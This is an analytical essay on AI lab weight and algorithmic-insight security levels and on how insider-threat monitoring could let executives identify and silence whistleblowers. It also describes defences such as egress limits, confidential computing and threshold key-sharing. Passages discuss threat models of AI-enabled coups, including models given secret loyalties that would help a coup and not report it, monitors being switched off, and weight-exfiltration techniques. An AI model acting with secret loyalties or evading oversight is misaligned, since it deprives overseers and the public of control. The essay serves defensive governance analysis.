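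In this account, leaders also use security to guard against whistleblowers. They tell the president about the project and ask for help in keeping it from China. If an employee later raises the alarm, the president is already involved and sees the employee as a traitor, and the White House can help to suppress or discredit the story. The essay also imagines a security team that wants AI to "surveil the network, and figure out which employees might be leaking", one of many uses that the project's leaders would have to allow or forbid.

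AI Futures Project doesn't examine what logs and background checks reveal about a critic, or how much an ordinary employer already knows. It wants to keep the weights out of terrorists' hands, but it also wants the public to know what the best systems can do and scientists to study them.

The other parts of the argument come from separate sources. Thiergart and colleagues describe the monitoring and vetting, and the NIST guidance they reproduce treats disgruntled behaviour as a warning sign. Writers on AI-enabled coups discuss leaders who might need staff to keep quiet. None combines these points into a case against weight security.

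### Who directs the monitoring

According to the NIST guidance, the head of a US government agency appoints a senior official to run and oversee its insider-threat programme. At a company, the chief executive would normally make that appointment. Under the SL5 Standard, the security, legal and human resources teams work together on the programme, and they usually answer to the same few executives. The standard's text on the programme doesn't require anyone outside management to approve a search, although the separate document on sensitivity levels might.

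Leaders can therefore direct the monitoring unless the company makes rules to stop them. But a bigger security team also means more people who could witness misuse. An executive who wants to know whom a critic has been messaging may have to ask an analyst, who can refuse, keep a copy of the request or tell the board.

Analysts can't act as a check if they don't recognise an improper search. If an executive tells them that a critic may be in contact with foreign spies, they have little reason to refuse, and need-to-know rules may stop them from asking for details. In AI Futures Project's fictional scenario *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, for example, the company discovers real spies, and its chief executive soon uses a confidential inquiry into insider threats as an excuse to get extra access from compliant staff. Because the scenario is fiction, it is evidence only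 that such an excuse is plausible.

Analysts also need a way to report their doubts. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's whistleblowing channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. If OpenAI organised its insider-threat programme as the SL5 Standard suggests, its lawyers would also help run that programme. An analyst who thought a search was improper might then have to report it to a department that had approved it.

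### What the records add to what leaders know

Messages, reading habits and personnel files can reveal far more about who dissents than records of weight transfers, which identify almost no dissenters. Leaders may not need any of this information, because many whistleblowers have already identified themselves. Transformer's article, written by a journalist who has worked extensively with whistleblowers, reports that they usually raise concerns informally, generally more than once, and that almost all of them then try an official channel before they approach the press.

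Records are more useful for finding the people who haven't spoken up. Suppose an engineer complains to a manager about a safety test. Chat logs may show which colleagues agreed with the engineer, and file logs may show who opened the test results the next day. If the engineer looks up employment lawyers on a work laptop, leaders may also learn that the engineer is about to take the complaint outside the company. They can then act before that happens, and against people whose views they would not otherwise have known.

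### Whether acting on the records silences people

Transformer points out that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff without giving a reason, and that dismissed staff could lose valuable future payouts. This gives staff a strong incentive to stay quiet. Yet dismissing a critic can draw more attention to the criticism. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026, they published a letter, the national press covered the dispute and 20 members of Congress demanded answers.

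Some AI researchers are also hard to replace. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist's commentary from early 2025, argues that the people who build AI may hold more power than their chief executives. It cites an estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, but adds that the number had since grown. Standout researchers were earning $5 million or more a year. Its examples of staff power include employees opposing military contracts, asking a US regulator to investigate their own company, and threatening to resign en masse, which brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI in 2023.

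In that last case, though, the staff used their power to restore a leader. Aschenbrenner, who didn't sign the letter supporting Altman's return, was in a small minority and had no such power. Scarce skills protect staff best when many act together openly, and monitoring is most useful against the few who would have to start such action. Brookings also accepts that leaders control the budgets for training models, that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, and that people who resign in protest may have little effect because others with similar ideas replace them.

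A dismissed employee may still be free to talk but can no longer see what the company does next. AI Futures Project guesses that a new capability typically exists for three to nine months before the company announces it publicly. If only two people know about a suspicious training run and fear keeps them quiet for that long, it may be too late to stop a secret plan when they do speak.

Vetting gives leaders another way to exclude a critic. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, lost his security clearance in 1954. AI Futures Project cites this as a precedent, saying that he was no longer needed and had started to oppose nuclear proliferation. He could still give speeches, but he could no longer advise the government on its secret work. Oppenheimer had a formal hearing, whereas the SL5 Standard's main text does not guarantee a hearing to an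 employee who loses access.

### What leaders could do without weight security

The table compares three kinds of company. The first keeps normal office records and has no special programme for protecting weights. The SL3 and SL5 columns list what each level adds for a leader who wants to find or stop dissenters. The SL5 column mostly follows the SL5 Standard.

| | Ordinary company | Added by SL3 | Added by SL5 |
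|---|---|---|---|
| Finding dissenters | Email, chat, file and login records | A dedicated insider-threat team, anomaly detection, and colleagues trained to report suspicious behaviour | Closer monitoring of people in sensitive jobs; reports of their foreign contacts |
| Private lives | Whatever the company checks at hiring | Background checks on everyone; screening every six months for people with sensitive access | A long questionnaire for everyone, repeated screening, and interviews with some people's referees |
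| Keeping evidence inside | Confidentiality agreements; ordinary file permissions | Strict limits on copying weights, with little effect on documents | Isolated networks and rooms without phones, which also hold research and model outputs |
| Penalties | Discipline, dismissal and lawsuits | Loss of access after an insider-threat inquiry | Suspension when "risk indicators emerge"; loss of a sensitivity level |
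| Reason for secrecy | Trade secrets | Protection against criminals and corrupt insiders | Protection against the most capable foreign states |

A leader can do most of the searching for leakers with ordinary records. OpenAI's reported leak-tracing tool uses messages and access logs, and the document at the centre of Aschenbrenner's dismissal was in Google Docs.

Leaders can also silence people without searching anything. Transformer recounts that in July 2024, insiders complained that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI said it had never tried to stop people from going to regulators. Meta used an arbitration clause to bar Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's former director of public policy, from promoting her book about the company. Another AI company, which Transformer doesn't name, sent a legal threat to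 the AI Whistleblowing Initiative, which was campaigning for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

The claim that leaders would have no such capacity without weight security is therefore false if taken literally. A weaker claim, that weight security makes the capacity easier to use and harder to resist, is more plausible.

At SL3, the main change is that the company assigns people to look for suspicious employees. An executive at an ordinary company who wanted to read a critic's messages might have to ask an IT administrator and a lawyer, and explain why. A company with an insider-threat team already has the people, software and procedures for such searches, so one more attracts less notice. This matters in 2026 because the leading companies appear to be at roughly SL3.

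SL5 gives leaders more personal information about staff, but it could have a greater effect by limiting what dissenters can prove. A comment on the forum post *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* suggests what a whistleblower would need to convince the public that a company's AI was secretly doing advanced research: outputs of that research, logs of the model at work, copies of internal papers, or a large volume of correspondence. The SL5 Standard protects research and outputs as well as weights, so an employee would find it very hard to take any of this out. A whistleblower could still describe it from memory, but the company could deny it.

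SL5 also gives leaders a national-security reason for secrecy. An employee who shows a reporter an internal report may be breaking a contract at an ordinary company, but at a company with SL5 security, leaders can say the employee helped a hostile state. Some of these accusations will be true, which makes false ones harder to dismiss.

Changes in the law could increase leaders' power further. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo suggests that better screening of AI staff may require exceptions to employment law, and points to US nuclear regulation as a precedent. The SL5 Standard also requires employees to re-sign their access agreements at least once a year and whenever the company updates them. A company could add restrictions at these times, and staff who refused to sign would lose their access.

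No leading company has reached SL5, so nobody has tested these effects at one. Classified government work has similar rules, but a government agency answers to courts and legislators in ways that a private company does not.

### Security as a defence against leaders

People who study power grabs mostly want AI companies to have more security. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, examines how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. The plotters might replace human staff with AI systems that obey only them, build secret loyalties into AI systems, or keep the most capable models for themselves. The report treats senior executives as the biggest threat inside AI companies, because they may already have the permissions they need or be able to demand them. It concludes that security measures must hold against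 "even the most senior insiders".

Several of its proposals would also hinder a foreign spy. Different human teams would control different stages of a model's development, and more than one person would review all the code. The company would compute a digital fingerprint of the weights right after training and store it in several safe places, so that later checks could reveal tampering. Staff could access models that lack safeguards only through an interface that logs their sessions, or with several people's permission. A company that dropped such controls to protect dissenters would also lose some of its protection against executives.

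Forethought also expects leaders to use security as an excuse. Executives or government officials could demand exclusive access to the best models on security grounds. A chief executive could ask for access without monitoring, perhaps arguing that it would save time or reduce legal liability. Employees would find such demands hard to resist. If leaders decide who gets an exception, strict controls can reduce everyone else's access while leaders keep theirs.

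Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards. It still expects them to prevent some attempts to seize power, because many leaders might try only if an easy opportunity arose. For example, a leader might never have considered a coup until a highly capable model without safeguards explained that it was the best way to achieve their aims and offered a plan. Limiting access to such models could prevent that conversation.

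The fictional scenario from AI Futures Project supports a similar conclusion. The company in the scenario set up automated monitors mainly to catch spies and hackers, but they are also the biggest obstacle to the chief executive's plan. They fail because the chief executive can get them switched off. AI Futures Project wants tamper-proof oversight of all employees at companies building artificial general intelligence, and says that a more secure company would have limited the chief executive's permissions. Its team members' guesses at the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become a dictator range from 2 to 20 per cent, assuming that AI itself doesn't take over.

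This advice can conflict with protecting dissenters, because logs of AI use can reveal an engineer's suspicions as easily as an executive's plans. Forethought wants companies to review these logs alongside each user's role and duties, and an employee who asks an AI about a strange training run might look odd if their role is unrelated to it. The logs help guard against abuse by leaders only if leaders can't keep their own use out of them or choose who reads them.

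### Secrecy and outside oversight

Outsiders depend more on staff for information when they can see less themselves. Transformer argues that whistleblowing is probably the only way for the public and regulators to learn whether companies follow their voluntary safety standards. Dangers may also appear while a company is using a model internally, long before its release. A company that restricts outside access on security grounds and also closely monitors its dissenters therefore weakens both outside scrutiny and whistleblowing.

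Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects to secrecy on broader grounds. Konwinski argues that medicine, aviation and engineering became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes, and that AI needs the same kind of correction from researchers outside a handful of companies. This argument doesn't depend on leaders having bad intentions, since a few honest people can all miss the same error.

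Secrecy may also fail against the adversary it is meant to stop. AI Futures Project notes in its essay that Stalin knew more than Congress did about the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. The group expects China to learn what American AI companies are doing regardless of secrecy, so publishing a model's capabilities and the arguments for its safety would reveal little new to China.

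However, the same history supports stricter control of insiders, because some of the Soviet Union's best sources worked on the project. Better vetting might have caught them. Hiding the project from Congress was a separate decision, which vetting would not have changed. An AI company can likewise guard its weights closely and still tell outsiders what its models can do. Konwinski's objection applies mainly when the company refuses to tell them.

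### The cost of leaving weights exposed

Weak security would still leave the danger of a power grab, because a thief could use the stolen model for one. A foreign government could run it without the developer's safeguards and use it to watch its own population or attack another country's computers. A rogue employee could sell a copy to an ambitious general. Hackers who can reach the weights may also be able to alter them, and Forethought warns that a foreign adversary could insert secret loyalties into a model the developer keeps using.

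A stolen copy of a model's weights would probably go to an intelligence service, not to regulators, journalists or the company's staff. Two secretive groups would then have a powerful model instead of one. Even if this made the company's leaders less dominant, by spreading a capability they might otherwise keep to themselves, the public would be no better able to restrain either group.

Even companies with no concern for dissenters may underinvest in security. Nevo observes that they bear only a fraction of the harm from a compromised model. If an adversary plants a hidden flaw for use in a future war, the developer's profits don't suffer in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security may also fall behind competitors that don't.

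In *Peter Jordan's quick takes*, Jordan doubts that stronger security is an improvement at all. If anyone could easily steal any new model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, so hardly anybody would pay for it. By the same reasoning, good security increases the reward for getting ahead. But this extreme case is a poor guide to realistic choices. Companies have spent enormous sums on training while their security was too weak to stop a capable state, so a moderate risk of theft has clearly not deterred them.

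An invented example shows how the two dangers might compare. Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance that a company's leaders attempt a power grab. With weak security, staff would stop half of all attempts, leaving a 2 per cent chance that a power grab succeeds. There is also a 30 per cent chance that a state steals the weights, and one theft in 50 leads to a seizure of power, which adds 0.6 percentage points.

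Strong security reduces the chance of theft to 10 per cent. If leaders are exempt from the controls and use the monitoring to intimidate staff, staff stop only 40 per cent of attempts. If the controls bind leaders too, assume that they block a quarter of attempts before staff need to notice anything, and that staff still stop only 40 per cent of the rest.

| Design | Power grab by leaders | Seizure of power after theft | Total |
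|---|---|---|---|
| Weak security | 2.0% | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| Strong security, leaders exempt | 2.4% | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| Strong security, leaders bound | 1.8% | 0.2% | 2.0% |

With these numbers, strong security is worth having only if it applies to leaders too. But if one theft in 20 led to a seizure of power, strong security would reduce the total risk from 3.5 per cent under weak security to 2.9 per cent, even with leaders exempt. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and the example leaves out harm short of a seizure of power, such as an unsafe product that a frightened employee doesn't report. It does show that a company can reduce both dangers together, which people tend to overlook when they argue about security in general.

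### Staff dissent when AI does most of the work

As AI takes over research, leaders depend less on staff to do the work and keep quiet about it. The scarcity of researchers that Brookings described in early 2025 gives them less influence if models can do their jobs. Forethought expects that a company with advanced AI could develop weapons "without needing any human workers who might whistleblow", and that a chief executive could have AI systems insert secret loyalties without involving any engineers.

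This could happen before companies reach SL5, since the Institute for Security and Technology expects automation to come first. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI has said it expects to have automated researchers by 2028. By the time a company had SL5's personnel checks, leaders might have few dissenters left to find. Monitoring would then add less to their power than automation already had.

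For now, staff supervise much of the work and can notice when something is wrong. But the number who know about any one project may fall quickly, which would make each of them more important as a witness. Leaders who wanted to prevent a leak would then have fewer people to watch and could watch each more closely.

AI systems might take over part of the staff's role as a check on a company's leaders. Forethought proposes training them to refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone bypass the company's security, and to alert independent parties if someone asks for help with a coup. Leaders couldn't pressure a model by threatening its salary, as they could an engineer. But they strongly influence how the model is trained, and they may be the people it would need to report. A model made secretly loyal to the chief executive would help with a coup and not report it.

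Forethought therefore wants employees to keep some influence over AI development even when AI could replace them, with different human teams in charge of different stages. Those teams would be small, and their members would need access to the models and to the security systems around them. Under the SL5 Standard, many of these employees would therefore hold the most sensitive jobs, where the company monitors people most closely.

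## Guarding the weights without watching the staff

A company can protect its weights partly by limiting what anyone can do on its machines. It can keep fewer copies, narrow the interfaces through which people use the weights, shield the weights inside the chip while the model runs, and cap how much data leaves. These limits apply equally to a spy, a critic and a chief executive, so the company can enforce them without knowing much about each person. RAND recommends them alongside logging and an insider-threat programme, so a company that relied on these limits alone would fall short of SL3. But the case for collecting personal information about staff weakens as the limits prevent more theft.

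### Fewer copies and narrower interfaces

Extra copies of the weights give a thief easier targets. A researcher might leave one on a test server, or an engineer might forget to delete a backup. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list Uber and Heathrow Airport among the organisations that have suffered breaches through additional copies of sensitive data. For SL2, RAND recommends that companies store weights only on servers, never on laptops, and keep every copy on a few monitored systems.

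To reduce the number of copies of its model weights, a company needs an inventory of its machines, and software that searches those machines for stray copies. The software can look for very large files or known fragments of the model, so nobody has to open employees' messages. The measure fails if the search misses a single copy. A company with customers around the world will probably need copies in several data centres, which limits how far it can reduce the number.

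A hardened interface lets people use the weights without reading them directly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that every application reach the model through one narrow, well-defended interface. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also suggests letting a message leave the server only if it answers an incoming request, so that malicious software on the server can't send out the weights unprompted.

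This blocks direct copying, but each answer still reveals a little about the weights that produced it. Researchers have used ordinary queries to recover one component of OpenAI models, the table that converts tokens into numbers. An attacker can also train another model to imitate the answers. The experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about how practical such attacks were.

Defences against slow extraction differ in how much they reveal about staff. A company can cap the number of queries from each account just by counting them, but it has to read queries to screen for malicious ones, and an engineer's prompts may describe a worry about the company. It could reduce this exposure by counting everyone's queries and reading only those from accounts that exceed the cap.

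### Confidential computing

Companies can encrypt weights in storage and while moving them between machines, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing protects them at that point by having the chip decrypt them only inside an area that the rest of the server can't read. Before the chip receives the key, it has to prove cryptographically that it is genuine and is running approved software, which is called attestation.

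Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* distinguishes three parties: the owner of the model, the user who supplies the data, and the service provider. Confidential inference can protect the owner's weights from the provider's staff, for example when an AI company rents a cloud company's servers. It can also stop the AI company's own administrators, or a hacker who has taken over the operating system, from copying weights out of memory.

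Confidential computing needs staff records only of who wrote and approved the software. It fails if an approved program leaks the weights or the chip has a flaw. It also protects only the machines that support it, and a thief can choose the least secure machine a company uses. In the newsletter article *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 points out that Google's AI chips did not yet support it, while Anthropic was using chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia.

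RAND places confidential computing at SL4. Its experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although the technology was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a data centre, which makes model weights harder to steal because they are so large. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, however they got in. The device that enforces the limit counts data on the outgoing cable and doesn't need to identify the sender or read any messages.

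Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the company limits outgoing data to 20 gigabytes a day. Sending out the whole model would take at least 100 days, no matter who tries. But thieves can compress weights, so, as *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) implies, a company has to base its limit on the smallest usable copy. If that copy is a tenth of the full size, the theft would take only 10 days, and the company would have to lower the limit to 2 gigabytes a day to bring it back to 100.

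A thief also has to share the cable with customers. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that a thief could probably use only a small part of the outgoing traffic, because faking a huge number of customer requests for months would be hard, and hiding data inside real answers might make those answers noticeably worse. The table shows the difference this makes in the invented example.

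| What the thief takes | Thief uses all outgoing traffic | Thief uses a twentieth of it |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy, 2 terabytes | 100 days | 2,000 days |
| Compressed copy, 200 gigabytes | 10 days | 200 days |

The limit also constrains legitimate use. Plain text takes about 4 bytes a token, so 20 gigabytes would carry about 5 billion tokens a day, which may be too few for a popular service. Redwood Research proposes to compress the answers with a weaker model whose theft the company could tolerate. One copy runs in the data centre behind the limit and another runs outside it. Both make the same predictions about what the strong model will write, so the data centre has to send only enough information to correct them. At Redwood's optimistic guess of 0.1 bits per token, the same 20 gigabytes would carry 1.6 trillion tokens.

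*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests going further by having the most capable models answer only short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full reply to the customer.

Opinions differ on how well this would work. The Redwood author, who is not a security expert, gave about a 25 per cent chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and about a 60 per cent chance that they would be a useful line of defence. RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts. Some considered the limits extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate users.

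Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, so it holds even if nobody notices the theft. They acknowledge that this works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. A company can improve the ratio by moving systems that need a lot of data inside the Weight Enclave, or by processing results there and sending out only a summary. A smaller model that writes a huge amount of text would be harder to protect this way.

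A network limit does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage drive. Redwood Research therefore suggests searching and scanning everyone who leaves the data centre. Such searches are intrusive, but they reveal little about a person's opinions, and few dissenters have reason to be in the building. The limit also does not stop a hacker from using the model where it is, without the company's monitoring. Anyone who can raise the limit alone can defeat it, so changes to it need the same two-party authorisation as copies of the weights.

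### What companies have announced

Anthropic gave the clearest public account when it described its new protections at the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company had introduced more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation for access to the weights, stricter change management, and an allowlist of programs that can run on staff devices. It had also added "preliminary egress bandwidth controls".

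These controls were weaker than the hard cap in the SL5 Standard because they depended partly on detection. Anthropic said its systems could block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggested theft. It expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would struggle to remove the weights before anyone noticed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* cites Anthropic as a company that uses egress limits for strong guarantees, but Anthropic described its controls more modestly.

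Anthropic designed the protections to stop attackers other than states, and said that it still had to improve its defences against sophisticated insiders. To set the limits, the company had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which unexpectedly also helped it to detect and respond to attacks.

Some of the stronger designs remain proposals. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes SL5 buildings with separate systems connected by one-way data links. RAND says companies could build these now with proven technology. But the buildings would have limited connections, fixed software and little physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and trial projects.

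### Methods that fit on a page

A page describing a training method takes up a few kilobytes. At 4 kilobytes a page, the 20-gigabyte daily limit in the example would let through five million pages. A whistleblower's safety report would also pass easily. Because documents are so small, an egress limit can't protect ideas, but it also doesn't harm most dissenters.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues examined this problem for RAND in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, drawing on 20 experts in security and AI. They define algorithmic insights as techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as a new model design or a better way to select training data. Some of the most valuable are small enough to explain in a conversation. Experts at their workshop thought an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, which modern language models depend on, could leak through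 an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

Such knowledge also sits in code, documents and people's memories rather than on a few servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways an adversary could acquire it. Six do not appear in RAND's earlier work on weights, and most of these involve watching or listening to people. The six include drawing secrets out of someone in apparently innocent conversation, approaching former employees, and reading a screen over somebody's shoulder. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, testers who tried to capture sensitive information just by looking succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts.

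States have good reason to want these ideas. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A thief can use a stolen method to improve every model they train afterwards, whereas stolen weights give them only one model. But a method is worth much less without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, so the danger depends more on who receives it than it does with weights.

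### The five insight levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which match the same five classes of attacker as SL1 to SL5. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and assumes the company already protects its weights to a suitable level. The table gives examples of what each level adds.

| Level | Protection of the insights | Demands on staff |
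|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Detect attacks on important devices; keep test models off the public internet | Sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers insights |
| ISL2 | Share sensitive research only with the teams that need it; encrypt devices | Attend security training; keep insights out of text messages and personal email |
| ISL3 | Create formal compartments with codewords; label files and block forbidden transfers; compare behaviour with a normal baseline | Use no personal devices for research; sign an agreement for each compartment; accept random checks of workspaces and devices |
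| ISL4 | Encrypt each compartment separately; mark each person's copy; monitor communications | Disclose relationships that could create a conflict; get approval for foreign travel; submit publications for review; accept searches on leaving |
| ISL5 | Use isolated, shielded buildings and separate suppliers for each compartment | Hold a government clearance or equivalent; work in one top compartment only; do no remote work; possibly live on site |

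Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with Dr Chen, a fictional researcher who selects training data. Chen needs to know how another team's secret training recipe performs with different kinds of data. At a company with no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2, the other team's leader sends a summary that answers the question without revealing the recipe.

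At ISL3, a member of the recipe's compartment writes the summary and sends it through a logged channel. The software raises an alert because nobody has sent anything between those two compartments before. At ISL4, two people must approve the transfer, and the summary carries a hidden mark that identifies Chen's copy. At ISL5, Chen doesn't know who works in the other compartment. The request goes through administrators, and the answer arrives on a storage device at a supervised handover point.

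Chen has done nothing suspicious, yet an ordinary question triggers an alert at ISL3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat a pattern of requests to several compartments as a sign of a possible spy. An employee checking whether one team's failed safety tests are linked to another team's secret training run would create the same pattern.

### Why protecting ideas means watching communication

A company can protect weights by counting bytes, but to stop a training recipe from leaving, it has to control the places where people discuss it. Software that blocks the transfer of secrets can rely on file labels for some documents. If an employee retypes the important part in a new message, however, the software has to interpret the message's text to catch it.

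At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explicitly recommend surveillance of staff with critical insights, combining records of their building entry, travel, unusual meetings, and "communication content and metadata". They also say companies should ban staff from sharing insights through any mobile messaging service, including encrypted ones, and monitor compliance. A security team with these records would have much of the information a leader needs to identify critics.

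ISL4 also includes canary traps. The company gives people slightly different versions of a sensitive document and watches for any version that appears outside the company. A leaked version can identify the person or group responsible, whereas an access list might contain hundreds of names. The trap works whether the document goes to a foreign laboratory or a newspaper. A whistleblower could avoid it by describing the document in their own words, but would then have weaker evidence.

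Surveillance doesn't stop a spy from memorising a short method and repeating it at home. The ISL5 measures restrict where staff can talk, travel and even live, because software on the company's network can't monitor a conversation in a restaurant. Dividing work into compartments limits what each person could repeat without anyone reading staff messages, but it can also hide wrongdoing from colleagues.

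The levels do give dissenters some protection. From ISL2 upwards, staff must be able to report security concerns, including abuses by insiders, without fear of reprisal. This should cover an employee who reports an executive for misusing the monitoring, but it might not cover one who objects to an unsafe product.

A company doesn't have to protect everything to the same level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that it might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights if it thinks the weights are the more likely target. Staff would then avoid the surveillance of communications that comes with ISL4, although RAND's SL4 still includes an advanced insider-threat programme. The company would have to accept that a capable state could probably steal its methods.

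A company could compromise by applying its strictest rules to a few secret methods and lifting those rules when the methods lose their value. Some methods give an advantage for only weeks, others for years. If ten people know a method that will be obsolete by spring, the company has no reason to monitor a thousand people's conversations to protect it, or to keep monitoring the ten in summer.

### Keeping less data about staff

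Data minimisation means collecting only the records that a stated purpose requires and deleting them when that purpose ends. It limits what leaders can find out about a critic, but it also makes a patient spy harder to catch.

Keeping file logs for only a short time can hide slow spying. In RAND's scheme, a standard operation by a capable intelligence service takes a year, and a top-priority one takes several. If a spy opens one document outside their own job every week for two years, and the company deletes file logs after 90 days, an investigator will find about 13 of the 104 openings and may see no pattern. The company could reduce this loss by keeping a running total of such openings for each account after deleting the document titles. It could also keep records of weight transfers for years, since these reveal very little about anyone's opinions.

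A critic benefits only if the company deletes the messages themselves as well as the security team's copies. In the earlier example, a search of six months of an employee's messages had a 71 per cent chance of finding a violation, which falls to about 47 per cent with 90 days of messages. Deletion can also hurt employees, because old records might clear someone of an accusation or show that an executive misused a model.

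Short retention also conflicts with ISL4, which puts important logs on media that nobody can erase. A company could encrypt each month's entries with a separate key and destroy the key when the retention period ends. But anyone who could destroy a key early could hide evidence, so the company would need to protect the keys from its own leaders.

A second rule is to collect no message content by default. The security software might record that an employee emailed a 3-megabyte attachment to an outside address, but not what the email or attachment said. An investigator would miss a training method pasted into an ordinary email, or a recruiter's first approach. Message content would be less useful for catching a careful spy, who would probably keep such conversations off company systems anyway. The rule only partly protects dissenters, because a record that someone emailed a journalist can reveal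 as much as the message.

The company could let investigators open specific messages after an alert. But if it keeps messages only briefly, the ones that explain how a spy was recruited may be deleted before an alert justifies reading them. An investigator could ask the company to preserve one account's messages while deciding whether there is enough evidence to open them.

The company can also replace names with codes until alerts about one person reach a set threshold, provided it controls who may reveal a name. In the earlier example of 5,000 staff, a detector run monthly wrongly flags about 565 ordinary employees at least once a year. If the company reveals a name only at the third alert within 12 months, it will identify about one of them, assuming the errors are random.

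Suppose a patient spy has a 10 per cent chance of triggering an alert in any month. The chance of learning the spy's name within a year is 72 per cent if one alert is enough, but only 11 per cent if the company waits for three. Waiting also keeps investigators from connecting a weak alert with something else they know about the person, such as a sudden debt.

Codes give less protection in a small compartment, where working hours and job titles may be enough to identify someone. They also do little for employees whose normal work keeps triggering the detector. In the same example, the detector flags 90 per cent of the 25 staff who contact outsiders in good faith. If it does so every month, nearly all 25 will reach the threshold of three alerts within the year. The threshold would protect them much better if the company counted only alerts about weight transfers, which these employees have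 little reason to trigger.

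## Controlling who can search the records

A company has to keep some records to investigate thefts, so deletion alone can't protect dissenters. They also depend on rules about who may search the records that remain. These rules have to cover ordinary email and chat as well as the security team's records. Otherwise an executive could get around them by asking an IT administrator for a copy of someone's mailbox.

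Automated searches need the same rules as manual ones. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on AI systems as insider risks, suggests using AI to summarise event and access logs that may contain signs of a harmful insider. Whoever writes the instructions for such a tool can search thousands of employees' records without opening a file, so a company would have to treat each new set of instructions as a search.

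A rule on who can search the records is most likely to fail when a leader appoints the people who enforce it, when the company has only hours to stop a spy, or when a leader declares an emergency.

### Approval from outside management

In the simplest design, investigators can't open an employee's records until someone outside management approves a written request. The request names the person, the evidence, the kinds of record and the dates. An approver might allow a search of 30 days of file transfers but refuse one of six months of messages. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI went through all of his communications. Under this design, an approver could have asked beforehand what offence the search was meant to find.

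The approver could be a committee of independent directors, an outside law firm or someone the staff elect. OpenAI already has several oversight bodies. The three researchers it dismissed in 2026 addressed their letter to its Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). It is unclear whether any of these bodies has a say in searches of staff records.

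Requiring approval for searches gives little protection if the chief executive can appoint and dismiss the approver. Directors are more independent, but only if the chief executive can't replace them. Fixed terms would help. The approver also needs to see the original alert, because an executive's summary might describe a critic as a suspected spy.

In the earlier example of 5,000 staff, a monthly detector that used all the company's records would send the approver almost 900 requests a year, and the approver would probably start approving them without reading them. A detector that covered only weight transfers by the 170 people with access to the weights would send about 42 a year.

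A rota of approvers could answer urgent requests at night. But a leader who declares an emergency can easily suspend the approval requirement, because an investigator with the right password can open the files without it.

### Encrypted names and five key-holders

Encryption can make it technically impossible to identify someone in the records without approval. *A Secure and Privacy-Friendly Logging Scheme* (Aßmuth, Duncan and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for records of who logged in to a company's machines. Each machine encrypts its records with a public key, which can't decrypt them. The company splits the matching private key among, for example, the employer, a workers' council and the police, and all three have to combine their parts to read anything. Several people in each group hold pieces of its part, and a majority of them can reassemble it, so one person's illness can't block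 an inquiry and bribing one person isn't enough to open the logs.

An AI company could use a simpler version with five key-holders, any three of whom can unlock a name. The key-holders might be the head of security, the top lawyer, an independent director, an outside auditor and an elected staff representative. The chief executive would probably control the first two.

The method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides a number in a curve. The secret number is the curve's height at zero, and each holder gets the curve's height at one other point. Three points determine a quadratic curve, but two do not. The arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by a prime number.

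In a small example, the prime is 17, the secret is 6 and the curve is 6 + 5x + x². Dividing the curve's values at x = 1 to 5 by 17 leaves remainders of 12, 3, 13, 8 and 5, which are the five shares. The first three holders can recover the secret by taking three times the first share, subtracting three times the second and adding the third. That gives 36 − 9 + 13 = 40, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 17.

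A chief executive who controls only the first two holders can reduce the calculation to 27 plus an unknown share. That share could be anything from 0 to 16, and so could the secret, so the two known shares reveal nothing about it. Guessing is possible with so few values, but real keys are far too large to guess. A chief executive who controls three holders can calculate the secret exactly.

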